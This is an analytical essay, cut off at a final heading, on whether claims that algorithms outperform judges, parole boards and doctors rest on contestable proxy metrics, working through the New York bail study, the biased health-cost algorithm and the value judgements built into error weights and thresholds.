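# Whether claims that AI decides better rest on contestable outcome metrics

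## What is claimed when AI is said to decide better, and how do defenders of human decisions reply?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and simpler statistical rules before them, predict outcomes that matter to decisions about people, such as whether a defendant will return to court, how long a patient will live with a transplanted kidney, or who will do well in a job. On many of these tasks they predict more accurately than the judges, doctors and managers who make the decisions. Some people still want to reserve certain decisions for humans on principle, even where an AI system might decide better. These are called reserved decisions. Critics say that reserving decisions sacrifices lives, liberty or safety, and much of the disagreement is about what "better" means.

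One much-studied case is bail in the United States, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In some places the judge must consider only whether the defendant will return to court, while in others the judge must also consider the risk of a new crime. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that uses the data New York judges have at the bail hearing. Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, described their findings in *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). He writes that if the algorithm jailed the same share of defendants as the judges do, it could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, although that figure refers to failures to appear in court. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without raising the rate of failure to appear.

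Sunstein himself compares the algorithm with judges, writing that society could use it in their place to prevent thousands of crimes "without jailing even one additional person". On this account, a city that still leaves bail to judges is at fault, because it accepts missed court dates it could have avoided or jails people it could safely have sent home. This is the loss from reserving, meaning the good that people lose or the harm they suffer because a decision is reserved for humans instead of AI.

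In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people regularly prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines in hospitals, on roads and in the military, "often at an extreme cost". He compares them to parents who refuse the measles vaccine because it carries some risk, without considering the risk of going unvaccinated. The preference also puts others at risk, such as the children near the road when a man who distrusts self-driving cars drives himself. Woods rejects the idea of a right to have humans do certain tasks, and he would even accept a machine that does worse than people today if it will soon do better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reports that another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, reached a similar conclusion. Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision, found each inadequate, and proposed that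 people insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Letting judges overrule an algorithm does not obviously remove the cost of preferring humans either. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Someone who wants to reserve certain decisions for humans can accept all this and argue that doing so is worth the worse outcomes. Woods cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that humans should judge humans because only humans can stand trial, and who would keep people involved in some decisions even if accuracy suffers. A defender can also dispute how much worse the outcomes would be, based on a difference between what people care about and what they record.

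### The reply in four steps

An outcome metric is a measured result used to score decisions, such as the share of released defendants who miss a court date. Most outcome metrics are proxies, meaning recorded quantities that stand in for something people care about but cannot measure directly, such as public safety or medical need. The thing a proxy stands in for is called a construct. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the constructs and proxies of eight influential prediction systems. For COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts use, the construct is pretrial risk and the proxy is re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. For a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the construct is child maltreatment and the proxy is placement in foster care or repeated referrals to the authorities.

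With these terms the reply runs as follows.

1. To say that AI decides better is to say that it scores better on some outcome metric.
2. The metric is a proxy for what people care about, or it records one value among several that bear on the decision.
3. Whoever chooses the metric thereby answers, in advance and for every case, the moral question that reservation was supposed to leave with people.
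4. So the measured gap between AI and human decisions overstates the cost of reserving.

Different people defend different steps, and the first step has the strongest support. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that statistical rules predict behaviour at least as well as expert judgement. In support of Meehl's claim, Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons. The rules were more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46 percent of cases and roughly level with experts in 48 percent. Experts were clearly ahead in less than 6 percent.

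Recht's explanation is that the terms of the contest all but fix the winner. Meehl compared experts and rules on questions with a short list of possible answers, gave both the same data, and scored both on their average success. Take all the people whose data look the same, and let q be the fraction of them who went on to miss court. If a forecaster assigns this group the prediction p, and S is the penalty for each prediction once the outcome is known, then the group's average penalty is

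q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0),

where 1 stands for a missed date and 0 for a kept one. The best p depends on nothing except q and the chosen penalty. If 20 of 100 similar defendants missed court and the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction for every one of them is 0.2. A rule that has counted past cases well will come close to that number, provided the future resembles the past, and an expert who departs from it will lose on average. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once people have fixed the metric, the best way of deciding follows mechanically. Meehl knew that an expert may notice something no table contains. His own example was a professor who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday but has just broken his leg. Meehl's answer was that one should then count how often such hunches turn out right, which puts the expert back under the same kind of scoring.

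The advantage of statistical rules is still real. If missed court dates are what matters, a method that reliably produces fewer of them is better. Recht's argument shows only that "better" depends on a metric. Enthusiasts for algorithms include the same condition in their own definitions. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, for example, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) credit algorithms with superior decisions "in furtherance of a specified goal".

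People who disagree about what judges should do can also disagree about whether AI judges better. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Versions of the case differed in which outcome precedent supported and in how sympathetic the defendant was, though sympathy was legally irrelevant. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced the judges. When precedent called for upholding a sympathetic defendant's conviction, the model upheld it every time and most of the judges reversed it. Other models, most of them newer, behaved much the same. In twelve of fourteen further runs, their decisions were closer to those of law students than to those of judges. GPT-4o was more faithful to precedent than the judges were, but Posner and Saran do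 not conclude that it is the better judge. Formalists, who think judges should apply the law as it stands, will say that it is, while legal realists, who think judges may depart from the law for moral or practical reasons, may well disagree.

The claim that metrics are proxies or partial has support from people who build and study prediction systems. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena, Chancellor and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target variable, the proxy that an algorithm is built to predict. The data scientists looked for validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and modest demands on resources, and they sometimes replaced a target that was too hard to predict. They may therefore choose a metric partly for convenience. Even a perfectly measured quantity may be only one consideration among several.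 *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), which shows that simple decision trees can reproduce judges' bail decisions, allows that accuracy may be neither the only nor the most important goal of a court system. Woods, though impatient with human deciders, agrees that "better" means fewer errors and that someone has to say what counts as an error. Safety alone, for example, is not enough to judge a car by, because nobody would want one that never exceeded five miles an hour.

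The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that an algorithm can predict reoffending but cannot settle the moral question of how much reoffending should count in a sentence. Whether someone committed a crime may have a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be may not, because that depends on a theory of punishment. A textbook chapter on algorithmic fairness, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, shows the practical result in college admissions. A committee that argues over each criterion can make room for talent, need and unusual experience. If it instead trains a model to predict grades, it has to express all of those considerations through its choice of target, and the data then determine the weights on the criteria.

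Solove and Matsumi come nearest to the full reply but reach a different conclusion. They argue that institutions adopt algorithms too eagerly and overlook what is lost when machines replace people, but they accept that more algorithmic decision-making could still lead to better outcomes. They also limit their scepticism largely to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, which excludes most of what a self-driving car does. Recht comes close to the last step when he remarks that doctors and trial judges "often consider benefits not captured in actuarial evaluations". If they do, some of what the metric counts as human error is an unrecorded gain. He offers this as a reason to be careful about removing discretion, but doesn't estimate how large the gain is.

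The last step of the defenders' argument does not follow from the others alone, so defenders can hardly do without a figure. A metric that omits something important may omit something AI also does better, and then the measured gap understates AI's advantage. Defenders also have to claim that human deciders do better on the goods the metric omits or undervalues.

### Evidence, scope and value

People who object to a metric often conflate problems of evidence (it measures badly), scope (it leaves something out) and value (it weighs things in a way others could reasonably dispute).

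A count of arrests is a distorted count of crimes, because police never learn of many crimes and choose whom to arrest for those they see. Luck also distorts scores. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, distinguishes a good outcome from a good decision, since the outcome also depends on events outside the decider's control. A judge may have excellent reasons to release a defendant who then misses his court date because a bus broke down. Much of that luck averages out over thousands of cases, but the bias in arrest records does not. Both sides of a dispute over such evidence may still agree entirely on what they would like to count. In that case, better records would settle the dispute, and could just as easily widen AI's lead as narrow it.

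Outcome metrics can also be too narrow in scope. Even if a court recorded every missed date without error, its records would not show that a defendant lost her job and her flat during three weeks in jail. A detention rate would not show this either, because it counts her the same as someone whom jail harmed far less. Sunstein reports that the bail algorithm does much better than judges "along every dimension that matters", but no dataset specifies which dimensions matter, and anyone who does so is judging what a bail decision is for.

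Even a complete list of outcomes does not settle how much each should count when they conflict. Two people may accept every number in the bail study and still disagree about how many missed court dates would justify jailing one more person. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the same point about composite scores. The choice and weighting of the components define what the score represents, so "statistical fit cannot settle the normative definition". Sunstein accepts that there is a choice to make, and counts it in the algorithm's favour that officials could set the balance between crime and detention wherever they liked and would see the consequences more clearly than they do now.

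The objection to a metric can depend on what the organization using it wanted. Developers of a widely used American health algorithm chose patients' healthcare costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from extra help. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that this case can be read in two ways. If the health system wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was a poor proxy, and a better one would fix the problem. If it wanted to save money, cost was the right thing to predict, and the objection is to the goal.

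Only complaints about scope and value bear on the moral question that defenders want left to people. Bad measurement can make a claim of superiority unreliable, but it gives no reason to keep the decision human once the measurement improves. Complaints about scope tend to become complaints about value. Once a court records lost jobs as well as missed court dates, someone has to decide how many lost jobs offset one missed date, unless one way of deciding does better on both. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which examines the assumptions behind comparisons of human and algorithmic decisions, also lists measurement error and omitted payoffs separately and notes that experiments have seldom studied either.

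Defenders of human decisions can make this reply without claiming that AI decides worse. Some evidence does suggest that AI decides worse in particular settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, describes a comparison in which a pretrial risk tool's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges did on their own. But that result relies on the same kind of metric, and a better tool could overturn it, while the reply is supposed to hold even where the algorithm scores better. Defenders can also make the reply and still care about outcomes. Missed court dates delay justice for victims and defendants, and a defender can want fewer of them while denying that a bail decision should be judged only by their number.

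## How can the choice of a metric settle a question of value?

Suppose a parole board and an AI system each decide the same 100 cases, and we could learn what every prisoner did after release, or would have done if released. Each can err by releasing someone who then reoffends or by detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Suppose the AI's decisions lead to 6 reoffences and 24 needless detentions, and the board's to 12 reoffences and 14 needless detentions. The AI's decisions lead to half as many reoffences as the board's but more errors in total, 30 against 26.

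Both comparisons use the same facts. To choose between them, people need a weight, a number for how much one outcome counts against another when they cannot have both. If one reoffence counts as much as w needless detentions, the AI's errors come to 6w + 24 and the board's to 12w + 14. The AI is better overall if

6w + 24 < 12w + 14,

which is true only if w is more than 10/6, or about 1.67. That figure is the break-even weight, the weight at which the two ways of deciding come out equally good. A person who thinks one reoffence as bad as three needless detentions should prefer the AI, and a person who thinks the two equally bad should prefer the board. Someone who scores the deciders on reoffending alone gives needless detention no weight at all.

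The AI is also stricter. The figures imply that it detains 16 more of the 100 prisoners than the board does, 6 who would have reoffended and 10 who would not, however many would have reoffended in total. A board that kept another 16 people in prison might have done as well, so the lower reoffending figure doesn't show that the AI is better at telling dangerous prisoners from harmless ones.

### The choices inside a metric

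The weight is one of several choices that turn "a good parole decision" into a number. Different people make these choices, often without meaning to take a moral position.

The most visible choice is which outcome to count. Anyone who scores parole decisions on reoffending takes a view of what parole is for, and leaves out other results, such as whether the prisoner finds work. A result that matters to the decision but is missing from the metric is an omitted outcome, and economists call the resulting error omitted payoff bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, write that state law usually guides the choice of outcome in bail tools. Tools for sentencing and parole typically predict some form of rearrest or reoffending, although a sentence also depends on remorse, personal culpability and what society thinks the offender deserves, which no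 outcome metric could record because they are not outcomes. Legislators therefore make much of the choice for bail, while the people who commission and build the tools seem to make more of it for sentencing and parole.

Whoever chooses a metric also chooses whose outcomes to count. A metric based on reoffending includes the harm to victims but not what another year of prison does to a prisoner's children. In business, the choice tends to follow the client's interests. Velogica, one of the systems Wang and colleagues examined, rates life insurance applicants by how likely they are to die or let the policy lapse. A lapsed policy may be a loss to the insurer but a sensible saving for the customer. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the similar case of a social media advertiser who targets advertisements to maximize engagement, which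 may not be best for society.

Reoffending can be recorded as a new arrest, a new conviction or what former prisoners report in a confidential survey. Arrest records include some people who did not reoffend, while conviction records miss more of those who did, so the choice of measure determines which mistakes enter the score and who suffers from them. Developers use the records that exist, so police forces and courts have usually made this choice years earlier for their own purposes. Developers can also choose a measure because it is convenient. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that grants driving licences according to predicted accident risk, but whose developers train the model on speeding violations because accidents are rare.

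Incomplete records can reverse a ranking even when nobody's values change. Suppose police catch only half of the parolees who reoffend, whether the AI or the board released them, and the number of needless detentions stays the same. The records would then show 3 reoffences for the AI and 6 for the board. Someone who thinks one reoffence is as bad as two needless detentions would favour the AI on the true figures, where its errors are as bad as 36 needless detentions and the board's are as bad as 38. On the recorded figures, the same person would favour the board, because the totals are 30 for the AI and 26 for the board.

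The period a metric covers also matters. With a two-year limit, a crime in the third year is not counted, just as the five-year limit in the British score for allocating livers leaves out later years of life. Sometimes the customer sets the period. Navigate, a tool that predicts which students will drop out, uses different targets at different schools: enrolment until the next autumn, graduation within four years, or graduation at any time. The last target counts a student who takes eight years to graduate as a success, but a college that wants students to finish quickly may not. The period can also affect how good human deciders look. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which New Jersey judges predicted the reoffending of 960 defendants in the late 1970s. The predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants had done 20 years later, but the judges may not have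 been thinking that far ahead.

Officials could debate the weights in public, but developers often set them by default. Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, counts every error equally, which means w = 1 in the parole example. Laufer and colleagues note that developers sometimes choose the penalty for errors simply because it is easy to compute with.

Developers must also decide how to add up the results. A total of 24 needless detentions is the same whether all 24 people come from one neighbourhood or from across a city, and whether each loses a month or ten years. People who object can add a fairness measure, but they have to choose which one. If two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect method can both give its risk scores the same meaning in each group and wrongly flag the same share of people who would not reoffend in each. Developers often treat fairness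 as a minimum standard that every solution must meet. This gives fairness absolute priority up to the minimum and no weight beyond it, which few people would defend as a moral view.

The last choice is the threshold, the level of predicted risk above which the system recommends detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that setting it requires "normative policy judgments". They say the algorithm's builders sometimes make these judgements alone, sometimes government agencies do, and sometimes the two work together.

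### Inductive risk

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts or rejects one may be wrong, and the threshold for enough evidence depends on how bad each error would be. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that people should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill, but can settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the problem in that form.

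He concluded that scientists make value judgements in doing science, and not only in choosing what to study, because they have to decide how sure they need to be before they accept or reject a hypothesis.

In the parole example this can be put exactly. Let p be the probability that a prisoner will reoffend if released. Releasing him has an expected cost of p · w, and detaining him has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that the detention is needless. Detention is the better choice when p · w is greater than 1 − p, that is, when

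p > 1 / (1 + w).

If a reoffence is as bad as a needless detention, the threshold should be 50 percent. At the break-even weight of 1.67 it should be 37.5 percent, and if a reoffence is nine times as bad it should be 10 percent. The formula can also be used to work out the weight that a threshold implies. An agency that detains everyone with a risk above 20 percent is treating one reoffence as equal to four needless detentions, whether or not anyone there has considered that weighting.

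A parole board has implicit weights too, and its members may never state them or apply them consistently. Rudner warned that people who ignore the value judgements in their work will make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and he thought objectivity required being precise about them. His argument favours writing the weights down, which an algorithm's builders can do more easily than a board. People who want to reserve parole for humans can still object that written weights are fixed in advance for every case, including cases that would have changed the minds of those who set them.

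A well-known objection to Rudner is that a scientist could report how probable the hypothesis is and leave it to others to act. Rudner replied that to report a probability is to accept another hypothesis, that the probability has that value, so the same problem returns. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault his argument, but revives his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers by strengthening both of his lines of argument.

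The objection is stronger for risk scores than for most science, because a risk score is already a probability and a board can apply its own threshold. But it does little to support the claim that AI *decides* better, because a decision needs a threshold and someone must set it. Even a bare probability depends on someone's choice of what to predict and over what period.

Later philosophers have found value judgements at other points in the work. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, notes that philosophers tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their results, but could not exclude them completely even there. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine learning systems, including those that score people's risk of reoffending, are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions. People have to make trade-offs when they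 design these systems, and some of those trade-offs affect some groups more than others. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values also enter through choices inside the design. She rejects the common idea that they enter only through the data and what people do with the results.

The influence may continue after a tool comes into use. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, argues that reoffending scores change how people reason about punishment. In her view, using them presupposes legal formalism and blurs the difference between establishing liability and deciding on the sentence. If she is right, a court that adopts a score may gradually accept the view of sentencing that its use presupposes.

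### The gap between a target and its proxy

*Ground(less) Truth* describes how a recorded outcome can differ from what decision-makers care about. Its diagram links five things: the data an algorithm can use (X), the information only people have (Z), the decision (D), the unobserved target (Y*) and the recorded proxy (Y). Human decisions depend on both X and Z, while an algorithm's predictions depend only on X. A social worker, for example, may hear something on a phone call that never enters the database. In many settings the decision also affects both the target and the proxy, as when a medical treatment improves a patient's health and raises their costs.

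"Target variable bias" is a systematic difference between Y* and Y. It has five sources:

- Outcome measurement error occurs when the proxy is a distorted record of the target, as arrests are of crimes.
- Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcomes. If tutoring saved weak students from failing, a model trained on their results may rate similar students as safe and so deny them a tutor.
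- Selective labels are gaps in the data that arise because people see outcomes only for some decisions. A board that keeps a prisoner inside never learns what he would have done on parole, so in real life nobody could simply count the 24 and 14 needless detentions in the example.
- Selection bias occurs when the factors behind past decisions leave some groups over- or under-represented in the records. Models that predict rearrest work less well for groups to whom judges have historically denied bail.
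- Confounding occurs when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. A judge may release a defendant because his sister has come to court and promised to drive him to his trial, and he may then appear for the same reason.

Measurement error can arise in any task, but the other four arise only where the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it, as in bail and parole.

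Most laboratory research on how people use algorithms relies on tasks in which these problems do not arise. Of 72 experiments that the study reviewed, 66 relied on the assumptions that the proxy was the same as the target, that people and the algorithm had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In one, for example, participants estimated the number of jellybeans, which their guesses could not change. The other six experiments each looked at a single complication, such as information that only the person had, and none studied intervention effects. The experiments can show that people ignore good advice on tasks like these. They are weaker evidence that a parole officer who overrides a risk score is making a mistake, although they don't show that the officer is right.

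Each of the five biases is a way of being wrong about Y*, not a value judgement. The diagram depends on there being a Y* that the deciders want to know. If members of a parole board disagree about whether their aim is to prevent crime, reward rehabilitation or complete a just punishment, there is no single target, so the gap between target and proxy has no single size.

Wang and colleagues use the term "target-construct mismatch" for the gap between what a model predicts and the goal it is meant to serve. A college that wants students who will do well might predict first-year grades, but some people think doing well means learning a lot, and others think it means graduating or finding good work. Wang and colleagues count this mismatch among the flaws that better engineering cannot easily remove. They also explain that a clear target attracts officials because whatever predicts it most accurately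 becomes the policy, which seems to "remove politics from policymaking". By the time anyone compares the accuracy of people and machines, the argument about goals has either already happened or been skipped.

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone goes further in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025), arguing that accuracy is "always relative to an arbitrarily chosen output variable". He disputes the belief that making an algorithm fairer must make it less accurate. Suppose an employer's model scores applicants by their similarity to current staff. Correcting it for bias will make it less accurate at measuring similarity, but may make it more accurate at predicting who would be a good employee. Cofone adds that such outputs can stand in for normative facts as well as ordinary ones. Who counts as a good employee, for example, depends partly on what an employer ought to value.

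He is right that accuracy is relative to an output, but "arbitrarily" is too strong, because some proxies track their construct better than others and researchers can often check which. A different output also would not necessarily change the ranking. An algorithm that predicts one outcome better than people do may also predict every other proposed outcome better.

### When health spending stood in for medical need

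The best-known case of a faulty proxy is the American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs to find those who needed extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its risk scores with patients' actual health. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

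The algorithm predicted costs well, and it did so equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) points out. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of these predictions would have found nothing wrong. Spending was also an easy target to choose in good faith, since sicker patients tend to cost more.

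The developers could fix much of the problem by changing the target. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target. A target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. Later researchers have tried to automate the search for a better target. The 2025 study tests a tool called AEquity, which compares possible outcomes, including total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and needed the records of only 1,024 patients.

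This is strong evidence that a metric can mislead people who agree about their goal, but weaker evidence that a metric can hide a moral disagreement, because almost nobody argued that medical need means spending. The moral disagreement begins with the choice of a better metric. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the case, describes the true outcome of interest as medical need, but also says that the scores should find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. The patients with the greatest need may not be the ones who would benefit most, because the sickest may be too ill for a care programme to help much. The improved target also combines costs with illness, so someone had to decide how much each should count.

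### What better construction can repair

The health case suggests an objection to the whole argument. If engineers can correct a bad proxy, perhaps bad metrics are a reason to build better algorithms rather than to keep decisions with people. Ludwig and Mullainathan raise this objection in the context of American courts. They accept that many risk tools there were no more accurate than judges, or had no effect on results. But they blame "shoddy construction" rather than machine learning itself, and conclude that a fragile algorithm is easier to improve than a fallible person.

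They are right about much of target variable bias. When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can reduce the problem of selective labels by using the cases of lenient judges, who release more people and so leave more outcomes on record. Researchers can also train a model on one proxy and test it against others to see whether its success depends on a quirk of the records. And they can estimate how large a measurement error would have to be to overturn a result. All of this improves the evidence about a target, and people who disagree about values can all accept it.

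Better design can also remove part of the parole dispute. Suppose the AI had to detain exactly as many prisoners as the board. For each additional prisoner it detained who would have reoffended, it would have to release one who would not. An AI that prevented more reoffending would therefore make fewer errors of both kinds, and would dominate the board however the two errors were weighted. People would still have to decide how many prisoners to detain.

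*Ground(less) Truth* recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be worrying about using it. A perfect predictor of arrest within two years would make no prediction errors, so nobody would need to weigh one kind of error against another. Better prediction therefore makes that value question less important. But parole officials would still have to decide whether arrest is the right thing to predict, whether two years is long enough, and whether preventing a petty theft justifies another year in prison.

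Developers can only partly correct for omitted outcomes. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest testing an algorithm on several outcomes, which they say is not yet standard practice, and basing its design on a model of what the human decision-maker is trying to achieve. Testing more outcomes helps most when the algorithm does better on all of them. Modelling the decision-maker's goals is harder, because judges differ. In New York City, the share of defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges was almost 25 percentage points higher than the share released by the strictest fifth. Some of this gap may reflect different views about liberty and public safety, and some may be inconsistency. Ludwig and Mullainathan also cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost, an effect nobody would want to build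 into an algorithm as a value. A developer who follows their advice has to separate judges' values from their mistakes, but the record of past decisions does not show which is which.

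## Do algorithms beat judges at bail, or only at predicting missed court dates?

Economists have tried harder with bail than with almost any other decision to separate what judges value from what they get wrong. Under the law, judges deciding bail must consider a narrow question, what the defendant will do if released, and courts record much of the answer. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose bail for this reason in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, and warned that predicting reoffending well does not show that an algorithm could improve sentencing. Bail is therefore a difficult case for the objection that a metric hides a moral choice. If the objection has any force here, it should have more where the aims of a decision are less settled.

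### The New York study

Kleinberg and colleagues had records of all arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, nearly 1.5 million cases. In 758,027 of these, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. The researchers set aside about 203,000 of those cases for a final test and used most of the rest to train an algorithm. It used each defendant's current charge, criminal record, past failures to appear and age, but not race. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions one after another, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm then estimates the probability that a defendant will miss a court date if released.

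Kleinberg and colleagues call missed court dates "crime" for convenience. The label has some basis, since missing a date can lead to a new criminal charge. But people who read in the abstract that an algorithm could cut crime by almost a quarter will probably think of burglaries and assaults.

The judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those they released missed a court date. They released more than 90 percent of the defendants the algorithm rated low-risk, but also almost half of the 1 percent it rated riskiest. The algorithm gave this riskiest group a 62.6 percent chance of missing court, and 56.3 percent of those the judges released did.

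This doesn't show the judges made a mistake. They may have known the risk and thought jail was too harsh a way to prevent a missed court date. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so on average the judges see similar defendants. If a strict judge differs only in tolerating less risk, she should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the next riskiest people.

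The stricter judges did not consistently jail the riskiest defendants first. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6 percent of all defendants compared with the most lenient fifth. All these extra people could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third did. The extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent, whereas jailing the same number of people by predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1 percent. This is the firmest result in the study, because it concerns only people whom lenient judges had released and whose later behaviour the court had recorded. It is also hard to explain by a difference in values, since a judge who cares more about liberty has no obvious reason to jail low-risk defendants ahead of high-risk ones.

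Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a larger change, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and releases the least risky. Sunstein's figures come from this simulation. With the share of defendants in jail held fixed, the algorithm cuts missed dates by 24.7 percent, from 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. With no rise in missed dates, it cuts the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent. The journal version by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) gives almost identical results. Because each comparison holds one outcome fixed, nobody has to decide how many missed dates are as bad as one detention.

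### Defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

The simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, and the data can't show how they would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The assumption fails if judges noticed something that isn't in the data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who know that a gang tattoo signals high risk and never release a young man who has one. All the young men recorded as released would then lack tattoos, and the algorithm would wrongly treat all young men as equally safe.

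Kleinberg and colleagues checked how much this could matter. They found that most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, which requires no imputation. They also repeated the simulation on more pessimistic assumptions. At each level of risk, they trusted the imputation for as many defendants as the most lenient judges would have released. For any further releases, they replaced the predicted risk ŷ with

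min(1, α · ŷ),

where α is a number that makes these defendants riskier than they look on paper. With α at 2, so that their risk is double the prediction, missed dates still fall by 21.2 percent. In the worst case, every one of these defendants would have missed court.

Even in the worst case, Kleinberg and colleagues report, 58.3 percent of the reduction in missed court dates and 44.2 percent of the reduction in detention remain, which would mean 14.4 percent fewer missed dates or 18.5 percent fewer people in jail. The working paper's own worst-case rates, 10.5 percent of defendants missing court or 23.4 percent in jail, imply smaller reductions of about 7.5 and 11 percent. The size of the worst-case gain is therefore unclear, but both sets of figures show a gain, even under an assumption far harsher than anyone is likely to believe.

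Missed court dates can be observed only for defendants whom judges release. Defenders of human decisions can use this problem, known as selective labels, to question the size of the algorithm's lead. But it doesn't show that missed court dates are the wrong outcome to measure, which is a question of values.

### Rearrest, violence and race

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered whether the algorithm might prevent missed court dates but worsen an outcome judges care about more. They checked what would happen to rearrests, and trained other versions to predict rearrests directly. The table converts some of their results to rates per 1,000 defendants, with about 264 in jail in every scenario.

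| Who decides | Miss a court date | Rearrested | Rearrested for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 113 | 191 | 14 |
| Algorithm trained on missed dates | 85 | 170 | 12 |
| Algorithm trained on murder, rape and robbery | 110 | 175 | 6 |

The algorithm trained only on missed court dates also cuts rearrests by 11.1 percent, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent, because the people most likely to miss court are also more likely to be rearrested. On these figures, the algorithm beats judges at more than predicting missed court dates.

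The choice of target still matters a great deal. Training the algorithm on the most serious violence cuts rearrests for those crimes by 57.3 percent, but missed dates by only 3.4 percent. Choosing this version over the first would mean about 24 more missed dates per 1,000 defendants and about 6 fewer of these arrests. Most people would probably think that worthwhile, but under New York's law at the time, judges were supposed to consider flight and not violence. The choice of target does settle a moral question here, as defenders say, but the question is which algorithm to use. The judges do worse than both algorithms on all three outcomes.

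The result also holds outside New York. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the exercise with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of those places asked judges to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. It could reduce this combined outcome by 18.8 percent without jailing more people, or jail 24.5 percent fewer people without increasing it.

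Reducing missed court dates could also come with greater racial disparity in jailing. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0 percent of New York defendants, 88.9 percent of those whom judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those whom the algorithm would jail. When Kleinberg and colleagues changed the rule so that it jailed no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, missed dates still fell by 24.6 percent. When they made release rates equal across groups, the Black and Hispanic share of those in jail fell to 82.0 percent and missed dates fell by 23.0 percent. Someone still has to choose between these versions, since they reflect different ideas of fairness. But the choice makes little difference to missed dates, and every version does better than the judges on that measure.

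### Arrest as a proxy for crime

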